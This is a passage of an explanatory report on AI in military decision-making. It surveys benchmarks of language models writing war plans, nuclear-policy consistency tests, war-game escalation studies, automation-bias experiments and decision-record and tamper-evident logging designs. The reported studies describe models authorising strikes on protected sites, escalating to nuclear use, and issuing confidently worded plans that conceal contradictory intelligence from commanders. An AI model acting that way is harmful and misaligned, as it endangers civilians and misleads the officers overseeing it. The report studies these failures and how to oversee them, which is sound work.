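The three small models at the bottom broke the law in 62 to 69 percent of the constrained choices. They frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. These models are small enough to run on a laptop, so an army might want something similar in a vehicle that has lost its link to headquarters. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory raised its violation rate from 69 to 92.5 percent. Even compressed, the small models averaged 17 to 20 seconds per decision, far over the five-second limit Li and colleagues had set.

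The larger models broke the law in 8 to 24 percent of the choices. Across all nine models, most violations seem to have come from failing to notice a legal constraint, since the models that mentioned more of the constraints complied more often. Refusals were a poor guide to compliance. The three commercial models at the top refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused scenarios from the former Soviet Union, which involved similar violence and legal problems.

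The scores deserve some caution because GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded every plan, including their own. For legal compliance, they used checklists written by military lawyers. In a trial on 27 scenarios, models with these checklists matched human experts' legal verdicts 89 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent without them. This result supports the compliance scores more than the tactical ones. Favouritism might explain a small gap between two leading models, but it is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the large and small models.

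### Missing facts and false ones

Li and colleagues imitated poor intelligence by removing 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the information in each scenario. In a separate test, they replaced the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from sources that looked credible.

Moderate gaps in information reduced Claude Opus 4.6's decision quality only modestly, from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20 percent missing and to 0.74 with 40 percent missing, but it fell to 0.52 with 60 percent missing. False information did more damage. With 40 percent of the facts contradicted, the score fell to 0.48, a drop more than three times as large as when 40 percent was missing. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 0.17 to 0.06 at the same level of contradiction.

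When information was missing, the models often planned around what remained and did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. If details about terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, a model might simply compare the numbers. Human planners make this mistake too. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives the American body counts in Vietnam as an example and cites a finding that only 2 percent of American commanders considered them an effective measure.

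When reports contradicted each other, the models tended to choose one version arbitrarily and ignore the other. This is worse than fusing the reports with Dempster's rule, because a fusion program can at least display the amount of conflict. A commander who reads a model's confidently worded plan can't tell that there were conflicting reports.

But some of the decline was unavoidable, because human officers would also write worse plans if 40 percent of their facts were false. Li and colleagues didn't test human officers. The scoring also has no category for recognising that the evidence is unreliable, so a plan that began with a reconnaissance flight might have earned little credit for it. The 0.48 is therefore a poor measure of how easily an enemy could fool the model. The description of how the models handled contradictions is more informative, but Li and colleagues don't report how often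 each response occurred.

Step-by-step reasoning improved compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points and decision quality by only 0.02. In the four large models that could reason this way, it removed between a quarter and a third of the legal violations. Li and colleagues think it helped because the models wrote out legal checks before recommending anything, though the written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their recommendations. They appear to have tested reasoning only on complete scenarios, so its effect when intelligence is contradictory is unknown.

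Li and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since. More capable models generally scored higher, so models from late 2026 would probably write better and more lawful plans from complete information. They also usually reason before answering, which could help them notice contradictions. But no model can recover a fact that nobody supplied, and false information would probably still make their plans somewhat worse. Newer small models may not be much safer, since Qwen3.5-4B, from 2026, did about as well as Phi-3 Mini, from 2024.

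### Asking the same question five times

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all the models tested tended to give answers with different meanings from one run of the same war game to the next.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 percent of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one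 in others.

The 43 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that chose its most common answer 80 percent of the time would give it five times in a row only 33 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options between runs, which may have caused some of the variation. Still, an officer who asks once can't tell whether the answer is the model's usual one or an exception. 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

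Asking the same question several times is an easy way to expose variation in a model's advice, but agreement among the answers doesn't make the advice sound. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Because answers vary, investigators who repeat a question after a strike may get advice that the commander never saw.

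### Escalation in war games

In the best-known early study of escalation, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight invented nations in a simulated 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, every model escalated at first. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' choices broadly agreed with those of the experts, although the models could be more aggressive.

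In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model made a concession, even when losing. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

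These results are hard to reconcile with those of Jensen and colleagues, who found that every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, though threats were much more common. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, but their length explains only part of the difference, since a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would give about a 28 percent chance over a game. The two studies also used different models, and Payne's players were competing for territory in games that usually ended in a knockout, which probably encouraged risk-taking. Neither study shows what a model would recommend to a real commander, but together they suggest that the advice depends heavily on how the question is set up.

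Deadlines seem to matter especially. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne's scenarios also differed in other ways and there were few games, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, war planners usually work against a deadline, and an officer who mentions it in a prompt may get more aggressive advice without realising why.

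One of these games also shows how a history of bluffing can mislead a model. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini noted the pattern and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. An army that starts ignoring real launchers after hitting too many decoys makes much the same mistake. Payne's other example is weaker, because Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose only a final warning, which the accident rule then turned into a war.

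### Looking for reasons not to strike

Speed is an attraction in planning as well as targeting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks decision-support systems could let the US military reconsider its decades-old 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions, while using fewer staff. Models can also read more reports, draft more alternative plans and play through many more war games than a human staff could.

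Language models might also catch discrepancies that people miss. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. Maven re-examines the intelligence behind targets and can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases, so a false entry remains until a person changes it. There is little public evidence that the new functions work, since the Los Angeles Times attributes the report that they have already caught anomalies to one unnamed person. It is also unclear whether a language model does the checking.

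Checking targets seems a better job for a language model than proposing them, because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, while a false nomination can kill people. The models tested in WARBENCH tended to ignore contradictions, which casts doubt on their ability to check targets, but Li and colleagues had asked them for a plan. A model asked only to find contradictions might do much better, which is worth testing directly. The larger danger is that officers treat a clean result as further confirmation of the target, even if the model only reread the same old records.

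Warnings also do not help if commanders ignore them. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts for intelligence that needed rechecking, and that commanders set them aside because they wanted to move quickly. If the report is right, the Americans had at least some of the automatic warnings they needed before Minab, and adding more to Maven will not solve the problem.

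CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. It also lists risks that apply to decision-support software generally, including distribution shift and a shortage of reliable data about combat. Some questions, such as what the enemy will do next, have no certain answer, however good the software. Officers under pressure may also rely on a tool because it is easy to use.

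CSET recommends mostly organisational remedies. Commanders should set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, and operators involved in lethal operations should pass an exam. Each unit should have an officer who records AI errors and user mistakes, and should renew its certification regularly. These measures are sensible, but language models will be difficult to certify because a unit's system may change substantially within months. Jensen and colleagues caution that their results hold only for the versions they tested, and that different prompts, documents or tools may change a model's behaviour.

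## What the person who approves a strike can and cannot catch

A person usually has to approve a target before an attack, whichever kind of model proposed it. How much protection this gives depends on what that person can see. For the vehicle beside the warehouse, the screen may show only a map symbol, the label "launcher" and a score. If the software mistakenly combined reports about different vehicles, the screen would not show the error, so an officer who rejected the target would have no evidence for overruling the machine.

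*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* gives the example of a "59% chance of attack". An officer can't interpret that figure without knowing how often such predictions come true.

Some errors are much easier to catch than others:

| Error | Can the approving officer see it? |
|---|---|
| The model labels a tanker as a launcher | Often, if the screen shows the original picture and it is sharp |
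| The software joins reports about two different vehicles | Only if the officer can open the separate reports, with their times and places |
| The database entry is years out of date | Only if the screen shows its date or a recent picture |
| The vehicle is a good decoy | Rarely, because the same picture can fool a person too |
| The model missed something, such as a family next door | Not from the nomination, so someone has to search the area separately |

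Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, takes two forms. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not alert them. Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike risked an error of omission. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

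### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. According to the Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's Aegis system recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending aircraft with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. An operator had left the identification equipment set to the airport's range, so that code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The large display screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

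Aegis supplied data that fitted an airliner, but the crew had to draw the conclusion themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the incident as a case of too little trust, and slightly overstates what Aegis did by saying that it identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews twice believed their system when it mistook a friendly jet for a missile. On March 23, near the border between Kuwait and Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators thought they were under attack. They received no identification signal from the Tornado and had about a minute to decide. Britain's Ministry of Defence also found that they couldn't see the wider air picture because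 their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

A general instruction to be sceptical of the machine can't cover both cases, because the Patriot crews trusted it too much and the *Vincennes* crew trusted it too little. The crews all lacked a clear view of evidence that already existed, namely the altitude trend on the *Vincennes* and the wider air picture for the Patriot crews.

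### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their own answer.

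Participants switched answers 23 percent of the time when they received advice. After AI advice, the probability of switching was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a modest background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

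In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages appear to be out of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following it, compared with 18 percent for the public.

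The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but that figure is probably too high. It should cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the calculation uses 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change.

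People did far worse when they couldn't check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulated drone-strike experiments with 558 people. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the symbol before deciding whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them a second opinion, which they didn't know was random.

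When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box still changed 65 percent of answers. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became 16 points more confident, although the agreement was also random. An officer whose first impression matches Maven's output may likewise become more confident without good reason.

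The cadets probably did better largely because they could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study had to rely on memory. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different participants and counted errors differently. An approving officer who sees a label without the underlying picture is in some ways worse off than either group.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty American personnel on a close copy of their job. The personnel searched sonar images of the seabed for threats while software circled possible ones. When rested, they accepted 27 percent of the wrong cues and rejected 22 percent of the correct ones. They found about 79 percent of the main targets with or without the cues. A night without sleep didn't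 change that rate, but it made their confidence a somewhat poorer guide to whether they were right.

If officers made errors at these rates on 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, they would approve about 27 wrong targets and reject about 195 correct ones. The share of wrong targets would drop from 10 percent of nominations to just under 4 percent of approvals. This is a useful safeguard, but a commander might not tolerate losing so many real targets and might be tempted to tell officers to approve more.

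Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can overstate how much it persuades them. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a study involving Britain's defence laboratory, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether faces were real or synthetic. Participants agreed with wrong AI guidance in an average of 17.9 of 40 cases. But people misjudge about a third of these faces unaided, so they would have given the same wrong answer in about 13 of those cases without the guidance. Correct guidance helped roughly as much as wrong guidance hurt, which left overall accuracy at about 66 percent. Guidance from humans had much the same effect.

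*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), provides the best evidence of too little trust. The study tested a replica of a real military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. This counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, but people in an experiment know they are being studied and have no commander demanding the next target. Aversion also doesn't establish accuracy, since rejecting a machine's target can be right or wrong.

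In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) also found that senior American officers were selective about which AI systems they trusted. They preferred systems with some human control, high precision, non-lethal uses and international oversight. But they were judging hypothetical systems, and an officer who sincerely values human control can still rush an approval.

### Lavender and the time for each target

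The most disputed account of real approvals concerns Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and, as quoted by Airwars, having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the magazine, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, and the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

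The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, also think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

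Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate without the review records. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent examination while some officers skip it. If the magazine's figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list, and checking that a target was a man would have caught very few of them.

Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, or about 17 twelve-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each it would take more than 12,000 hours. For any list of targets:

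time per review = (reviewers × hours each) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

The table applies this to 1,000 targets, the reported total for the first day in Iran. Twenty reviewers is the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps team that uses Maven. The number who reviewed targets in Iran isn't public.

| Period | Reviewers | Hours each | Reviews per target | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 minutes |
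| One day | 20 | 12 | 2 | 7 minutes |
| One hour | 20 | 1 | 1 | 72 seconds |
| One day | 84 | 12 | 2 | 30 minutes |

These are upper limits, because they leave no time for meals, handovers or hard cases. Still, the last row suggests that careful review is feasible. An army that once needed more than 2,000 people for this work could spare 84 to check the results. Half an hour may be too long when the target is a mobile launcher that is about to leave, but the delay would have had almost no downside for a building like the Minab school.

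### Remedies and their measured effects

Giving the approver independent evidence looks like the most promising remedy, though its effect in real targeting is unmeasured. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the machine's output for themselves. For a strike, that could mean showing the approver the original picture, its date and each separate report, or asking a second officer to judge the picture before seeing the label. If two officers err independently at the rates from the sonar study, requiring both to approve would let through about 7 of every 100 wrong targets instead of 27, but would also cut approvals of correct targets from 78 to 61 percent.

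Asking people to commit to an answer first isn't enough by itself. Holbrook and colleagues did this, and most participants still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Making people justify their decisions may help more. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that making people think before they relied on an AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Neither experiment involved soldiers, and officers could easily start pasting the same written justification into every file.

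The cadets' results are encouraging about training, but they don't prove that it works. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52 percent, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The cadets paid attention to whether an adviser was well tested, switching answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was and 4.6 percent when it wasn't, while the public made almost no distinction. A short course could backfire if a little familiarity makes people rely on AI more, as Horowitz and Kahn suggest.

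There is little direct evidence on the effects of a slower tempo. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with better-hidden aircraft. More time probably helps only if the officer has something to check.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A more accurate Maven should produce fewer wrong nominations, but officers may become less likely to catch those that remain.

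### Essential, nominal or too slow

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can consider what the model has no data on, such as why a family might be near a military vehicle, and can refuse to attack. The experiments give them some support. Cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they could check, and Israeli personnel were most wary of the algorithm when more civilians were at risk.

Critics reply that these conditions often don't hold in combat. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight largely a formality. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical pilot whose drone supplies a rapid list of targets. One is a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat, and the pilot misses the error in the rush. Approval may then do little except create a moral crumple zone, in which the pilot takes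 the blame for an error that was almost impossible to catch.

Some military researchers worry instead that people will trust AI too little or control it too closely. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* warns that distrust of AI can prolong the approval of targets. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. They would have commanders set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, then let machines act within them, much as Western armies say they treat junior officers. This seems reasonable for a drone searching an empty sea but is harder to accept for a strike in a town, because a junior officer who doubts that a building is military can ask what the commander would want, and has to answer for the result. Hepworth and colleagues themselves think that machines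 can meet several of the principles behind this style of command only in some contexts.

The 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, which foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor them, makes the dispute more urgent. Both sides would benefit from knowing how many errors approving officers catch. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to consider what the person and the machine can do as a single system in a given setting. An army could measure how well its officers catch errors by slipping known false nominations into the queue during exercises and counting how many they approve, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags.

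## What a decision record must contain, and whether the system's own explanation can be trusted

To work out why an officer approved a wrong target, investigators need to know what the officer saw. Ordinary software logs are little help because engineers design them for finding faults. They may show that every server ran normally, but not which picture the analyst opened. A decision record covers one strike from the first sensor reading to the damage assessment. A reviewer with the right clearance should be able to understand it without relying on what the people involved remember.

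### One strike, field by field

The table shows a completed record for the vehicle beside the warehouse, assuming the model labelled a water tanker as a launcher. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of each input | Drone film, 14:02. Radar return from a moving vehicle 6 km to the north, 13:42. Radio signal from the same road, 13:20. Database entry "military depot" for the warehouse, last check 14 months ago | Was the evidence fresh, and did it come from separate sources? |
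| Links between inputs | Fusion software joined the film, radar and radio reports, match score 0.58 | What made three reports into one vehicle? |
| Model and software | Vision model 12.3, fusion software 4.1, alert threshold 0.60 | Can investigators test the same system? |
| Output with confidence | 14:03: launcher 0.81, tanker 0.14, other 0.05 | How strongly did the model favour its label? |
| Alternatives rejected | A planner turned down a second drone pass at 14:20 because the launcher might leave | Could the force have checked further? |
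| What the operator was shown | 14:05:20: map symbol, "launcher 0.81", "3 sources". The film was one click away. No tanker score, no database date | Could the analyst have caught the error? |
| Approvals and overrides | Analyst dismissed a weak-match warning at 14:05:49 and approved at 14:05:58. Lawyer approved at 14:09, commander at 14:11 | Who decided, how quickly, and against what advice? |
| Clocks | Drone and command post agree to 0.1 seconds. Last check of the radar's clock at 06:00 | Is the order of events right? |
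| Outcome | Impact at 14:16. Next day's assessment: water tanker, driver dead | Was the label correct? |

The entry showing what was on the screen matters most for judging the analyst, and it is easily lost because a display normally redraws without keeping a copy. Here the analyst dismissed a warning, never opened the film and approved the target after 38 seconds, which looks careless. The display also left out the tanker score and the age of the database entry, and somebody chose that layout. A good record identifies the software version and settings, and the people who approved them.

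The rejected drone pass would have taken place only four minutes after the impact. A court considering whether the force took feasible precautions would probably want to know that.

Synchronised times could decide this case. Suppose the stored film shows the vehicle already parked by the warehouse at 13:38, but the radar recorded a moving vehicle 6 km away at 13:42. If both clocks were right, the fusion software must have treated two different vehicles as one. But if the radar's clock was ten minutes fast, the sighting happened at 13:32, and a vehicle driving at 60 km/h would have reached the warehouse at 13:38. Nobody can tell whether there were one or two vehicles without knowing how far each clock was off.

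For an autonomous weapon, the record needs the activation settings and the model's output for each of the last sensor frames, in place of the operator's screen. For a language model, it needs the full prompt, the documents the model retrieved, the settings and the complete answer. An article in The Cipher Brief argues for similar records in intelligence analysis, which would also include the reasons for choosing a particular model.

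### The rules so far

Rules for American intelligence agencies already cover some of these fields. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the office that oversees the agencies, requires them to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. It also provides for a central registry of models and traceability between inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". But agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security, and those exceptions could cover a good deal of targeting intelligence.

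A separate standard from December 2024 covers public and commercial information, including AI services, Federal News Network reported. It explains how to cite classification models and generative AI, according to MeriTalk. Pangea Research, which interprets the standard for practitioners, says readers need details such as the model version, prompt, training data, accuracy rate and confidence threshold to judge an output. Analysts must also keep a copy of any fast-changing source that shaped their conclusions for at least a year. A year would have been too short for the al-Rawi case, where the question about AI came two years after the strike.

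ExecutiveGov reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has a standard label for products that no human has touched. The label would presumably not appear on a product that an analyst only glanced at before passing it on.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would go further for lethal targeting by requiring agencies to label AI outputs with the system or model, the task it performed and a contact who can answer questions. The label would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the data on an intelligence system. The Senate intelligence committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May (JNS, *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*), and the House committee approved its version in July (ExecutiveGov, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*,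 2026).

The label proposed in the Senate bill would not include the model's confidence or the age of its inputs. The bill also does not clearly require the label to stay attached when data moves into a military system such as Maven, where an approving officer would need it. Another part of the bill covers logging the actions and inputs of AI agents, but it only requires the Director of National Intelligence to consider such rules. That part also excludes software that only advises a person, as most targeting software does.

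MeriTalk reports that the details required by the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on AI-written code go into an evidence package for the software. If a decision record gave the software version, an investigator could check that package to see which AI models had helped write or test that version.

### Provenance graphs

A table lists the inputs to a decision but doesn't show very well how they depend on one another. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, represents these dependencies as a graph. It has three kinds of node. *Entities* are things such as a picture or a label, *activities* are processes such as classification, and *agents* are the people, organisations or software responsible for them. Named arrows connect the nodes. Part of the graph for the invented strike would contain these links:

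- the label "launcher 0.81" *wasGeneratedBy* the classification at 14:03
- the classification *used* the drone film and vision model 12.3
- the nomination *wasDerivedFrom* the label, the fused track and the database entry
- the approval *wasAssociatedWith* the analyst, who *actedOnBehalfOf* the commander

Following the arrows back from the nomination can reveal double counting. Suppose the radio unit couldn't locate its signal precisely and assigned it to the warehouse because the database called the building a military depot. The paths from the radio report and the database entry would then meet at the same node, and the "3 sources" on the screen would amount to fewer than three independent sources. Agencies that conceal their sources from one another could still share a meaningless code for each one, so that software could detect a match without revealing the source.

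Software can also follow the links forwards. When someone corrects a database entry, it can find every nomination that depends on that entry. This might have helped at Minab, but only if someone had linked the analyst's 2019 remarks to the school's database entry. A graph contains only the links that people and programs record, so a phone call that persuaded the commander will be missing unless somebody enters it.

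### Tamper-evident logs

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the record since the strike. A *hash function*, H, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. In a tamper-evident log, each hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

e(i) is entry number i, and h(i) is the hash stored with it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a three-digit toy version shows the mechanism. Starting from a hash of 1, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the new entry and keeps the last three digits.

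| Entry | Original value | Hash | Value after a later edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of database entry, months | 14 | 189 | 4 | 059 |
| Launcher score, percent | 81 | 376 | 81 | 466 |
| Analyst's review, seconds | 38 | 126 | 38 | 756 |

Someone has changed 14 months to 4 to make the evidence look fresher. The other two entries are untouched, but their hashes no longer match. An inspector who kept the final hash, 126, recalculates the chain, gets 756 and knows that somebody has edited the log. (The toy function would be easy to cheat. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same hash.)

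The inspector has to keep the final hash out of reach of anyone who can edit the log. Otherwise, someone who controls the whole log can alter it and recalculate every hash to make the forgery consistent, or delete the last hour of entries. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps with hashes in 1991, and their company later printed its hashes in The New York Times, where no customer could alter them. An army could send a hash to its inspector general every minute. This would reveal nothing about the log's contents if each entry included random data to prevent guessing.

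The hash chain proves that an entry existed in its present form when the inspector received the hash. This is useful because the people with the most reason to alter a record after a bad strike may be the ones who keep it. The chain can't prove that the original entry was true, or reveal an event that nobody logged. If a spoofed receiver recorded a false position, or an analyst typed "no civilians seen" without looking, the log preserves that entry unchanged.

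### The TRACE robot

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) tested a decision record on a simulated warehouse robot. The framework, TRACE, logs which sensor readings support each object the robot detects, what the robot infers from them, which actions it considers and what would have changed its choice. For example, when a worker came within 1.5 metres, the robot stopped. The log recorded a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason, and showed that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

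Across 500 decision cycles, TRACE linked an average of 98.6 percent of the factors in each decision to a sensor reading through a documented chain. Temel also reports that the log had no gaps 99.0 percent of the time, and that 98.1 percent of decisions had a complete entry for the action, the alternatives and the reason.

The 98.1 percent figure conflicts with the paper's count of 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make it 95.4 percent. The lower figure mostly reflects the failure rates Temel programmed into the simulation, which cut short 2 percent of the reasons and lost 2.5 percent of the "what would have changed" entries. Temel also compared TRACE with existing explanation methods, but estimated their scores without running them.

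The test conditions were far from combat: in a simulated warehouse of 50 by 30 metres, the robot met pedestrians and a forklift but no enemy. The scores measure whether fields and links exist, not whether they are true, so a robot that mistook a decoy for a person could score just as well. TRACE also logs that a classifier detected a pedestrian but not why, which is what investigators would most want to know about the tanker. Temel acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether investigators find the records useful.

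### Storage, capture and reruns

Storage is a smaller obstacle for strikes than for robots because strikes are much rarer. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would generate 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of records a day, so six months of data from 100,000 robots would exceed 30 petabytes before compression. For a strike, one gigabyte per target should hold the key images and a screen recording, so records for 1,000 targets would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Temel suggests keeping every detail for 24 hours and then reducing records of routine decisions to summaries. An army would have to keep the full record of every nomination for longer, including rejected ones, because allegations of civilian harm can arrive much later.

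It is harder to preserve the decision record of a weapon that destroys itself. A drone can send its record home before impact, but jamming may block the transmission, and the signal may give away the drone's position. A SHA-256 hash of the record is only 32 bytes, so it could get through a poor link. Investigators could use the hash to verify the record on a memory chip found later, but it would be useless if the chip had burned.

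The enemy may find the chip first and learn what the weapon looks for. To prevent this, the drone can encrypt each entry so that only headquarters can read it. In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a further safeguard in which the device replaces its key after every entry and erases the old one. Anyone who captures the device then can't read the earlier entries, and can't change them without being detected.

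Investigators may also be unable to repeat the decision. They can rerun an image classifier if the army has kept the exact model, settings and picture, but a language model's answers can vary even with random sampling turned off. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times this way and got 80 different answers, because changes in the server's workload slightly altered the order of the arithmetic. Modified software made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly. Without such software, investigators must rely on the copy of the answer in the record. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model before the investigation.

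### Zaporizhzhia: a strike reconstructed from wreckage

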